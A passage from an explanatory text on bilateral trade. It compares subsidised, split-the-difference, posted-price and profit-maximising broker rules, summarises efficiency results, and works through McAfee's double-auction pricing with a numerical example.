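where t runs from the lowest possible limit of the buyer to the highest possible cost of the seller. The expression inside the integral is the chance that a price t suits both sides. When both limits range evenly from $0 to $100, the subsidy is $16.67 a negotiation, exactly as much as the average gain from trade.

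A platform must therefore choose what to give up. The table compares four choices for limits that range evenly from $0 to $100.

| Rules | Worthwhile trades completed | Share of the possible gains | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports with a subsidy | 100% | 100% | Trade, and the platform loses $40 |
| Sealed offers, split the difference | 56% | 84% | Trade at $70 |
| A posted price of $50, yes or no | 50% | 75% | No trade |
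| A broker that maximises its own profit | 25% | 50% | No trade |

In this case, no voluntary scheme without a subsidy does better than the one in the second row. Under the posted price, traders have nothing to misstate because they can only accept or refuse, but every deal in which both limits are above $50 or both are below it is lost. The broker in the last row trades only if the buyer's limit is at least $50 above the seller's, because restricting trade lets it buy low and sell high. A platform that sets the rules for its own profit may therefore cost traders more than the manipulation it prevents.

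Other ranges of limits can give worse results. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, prove that the best voluntary scheme without a subsidy always keeps at least half of the possible gains, and for some distributions barely more than half. Earlier work had shown only that the worst case lay between 32 and 74 per cent. Designing the best scheme requires knowing the exact distribution of limits, which a real platform could only estimate.

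Fully efficient trade can be possible when the theorem's conditions are not met. If every buyer's limit is above $80 and every seller's cost is below $70, every trade can happen at a fixed price of $75. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example with only two possible values on each side, where a seller's cost is 1 or 4 and a buyer's limit is 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then leads to a trade exactly when one is worthwhile. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that fully efficient trade also becomes possible if the parties dislike risk strongly enough, or if their wealth affects their choices enough. This result is less likely to help software agents instructed to maximise average profit.

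Other solutions change the conditions of the trade. *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups* (2023) lists three, none of which it considers feasible in practice: forcing at least one side to reveal its true limit, forcing at least one side to take part, or subsidising the trade. They might be feasible inside a firm, where the buying and selling agents have to follow the firm's instructions.

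Open markets can do better by bringing in more traders. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a method, published by Preston McAfee in 1992, that sets prices from the bids of traders who are left out. Suppose three buyers have limits of $100, $90 and $75, and three sellers have costs of $60, $70 and $80. Two trades are worthwhile, and the excluded bids of $75 and $80 suggest a price of $77.50, which all four remaining traders can accept. None of the four can get a better price by misstating its limit. When the excluded bids give a price that some of the remaining traders can't accept, the method drops the least valuable trade and sets prices from that pair's bids instead. The market then loses at most one trade, usually the least valuable, whereas a single buyer and seller may lose their only trade.
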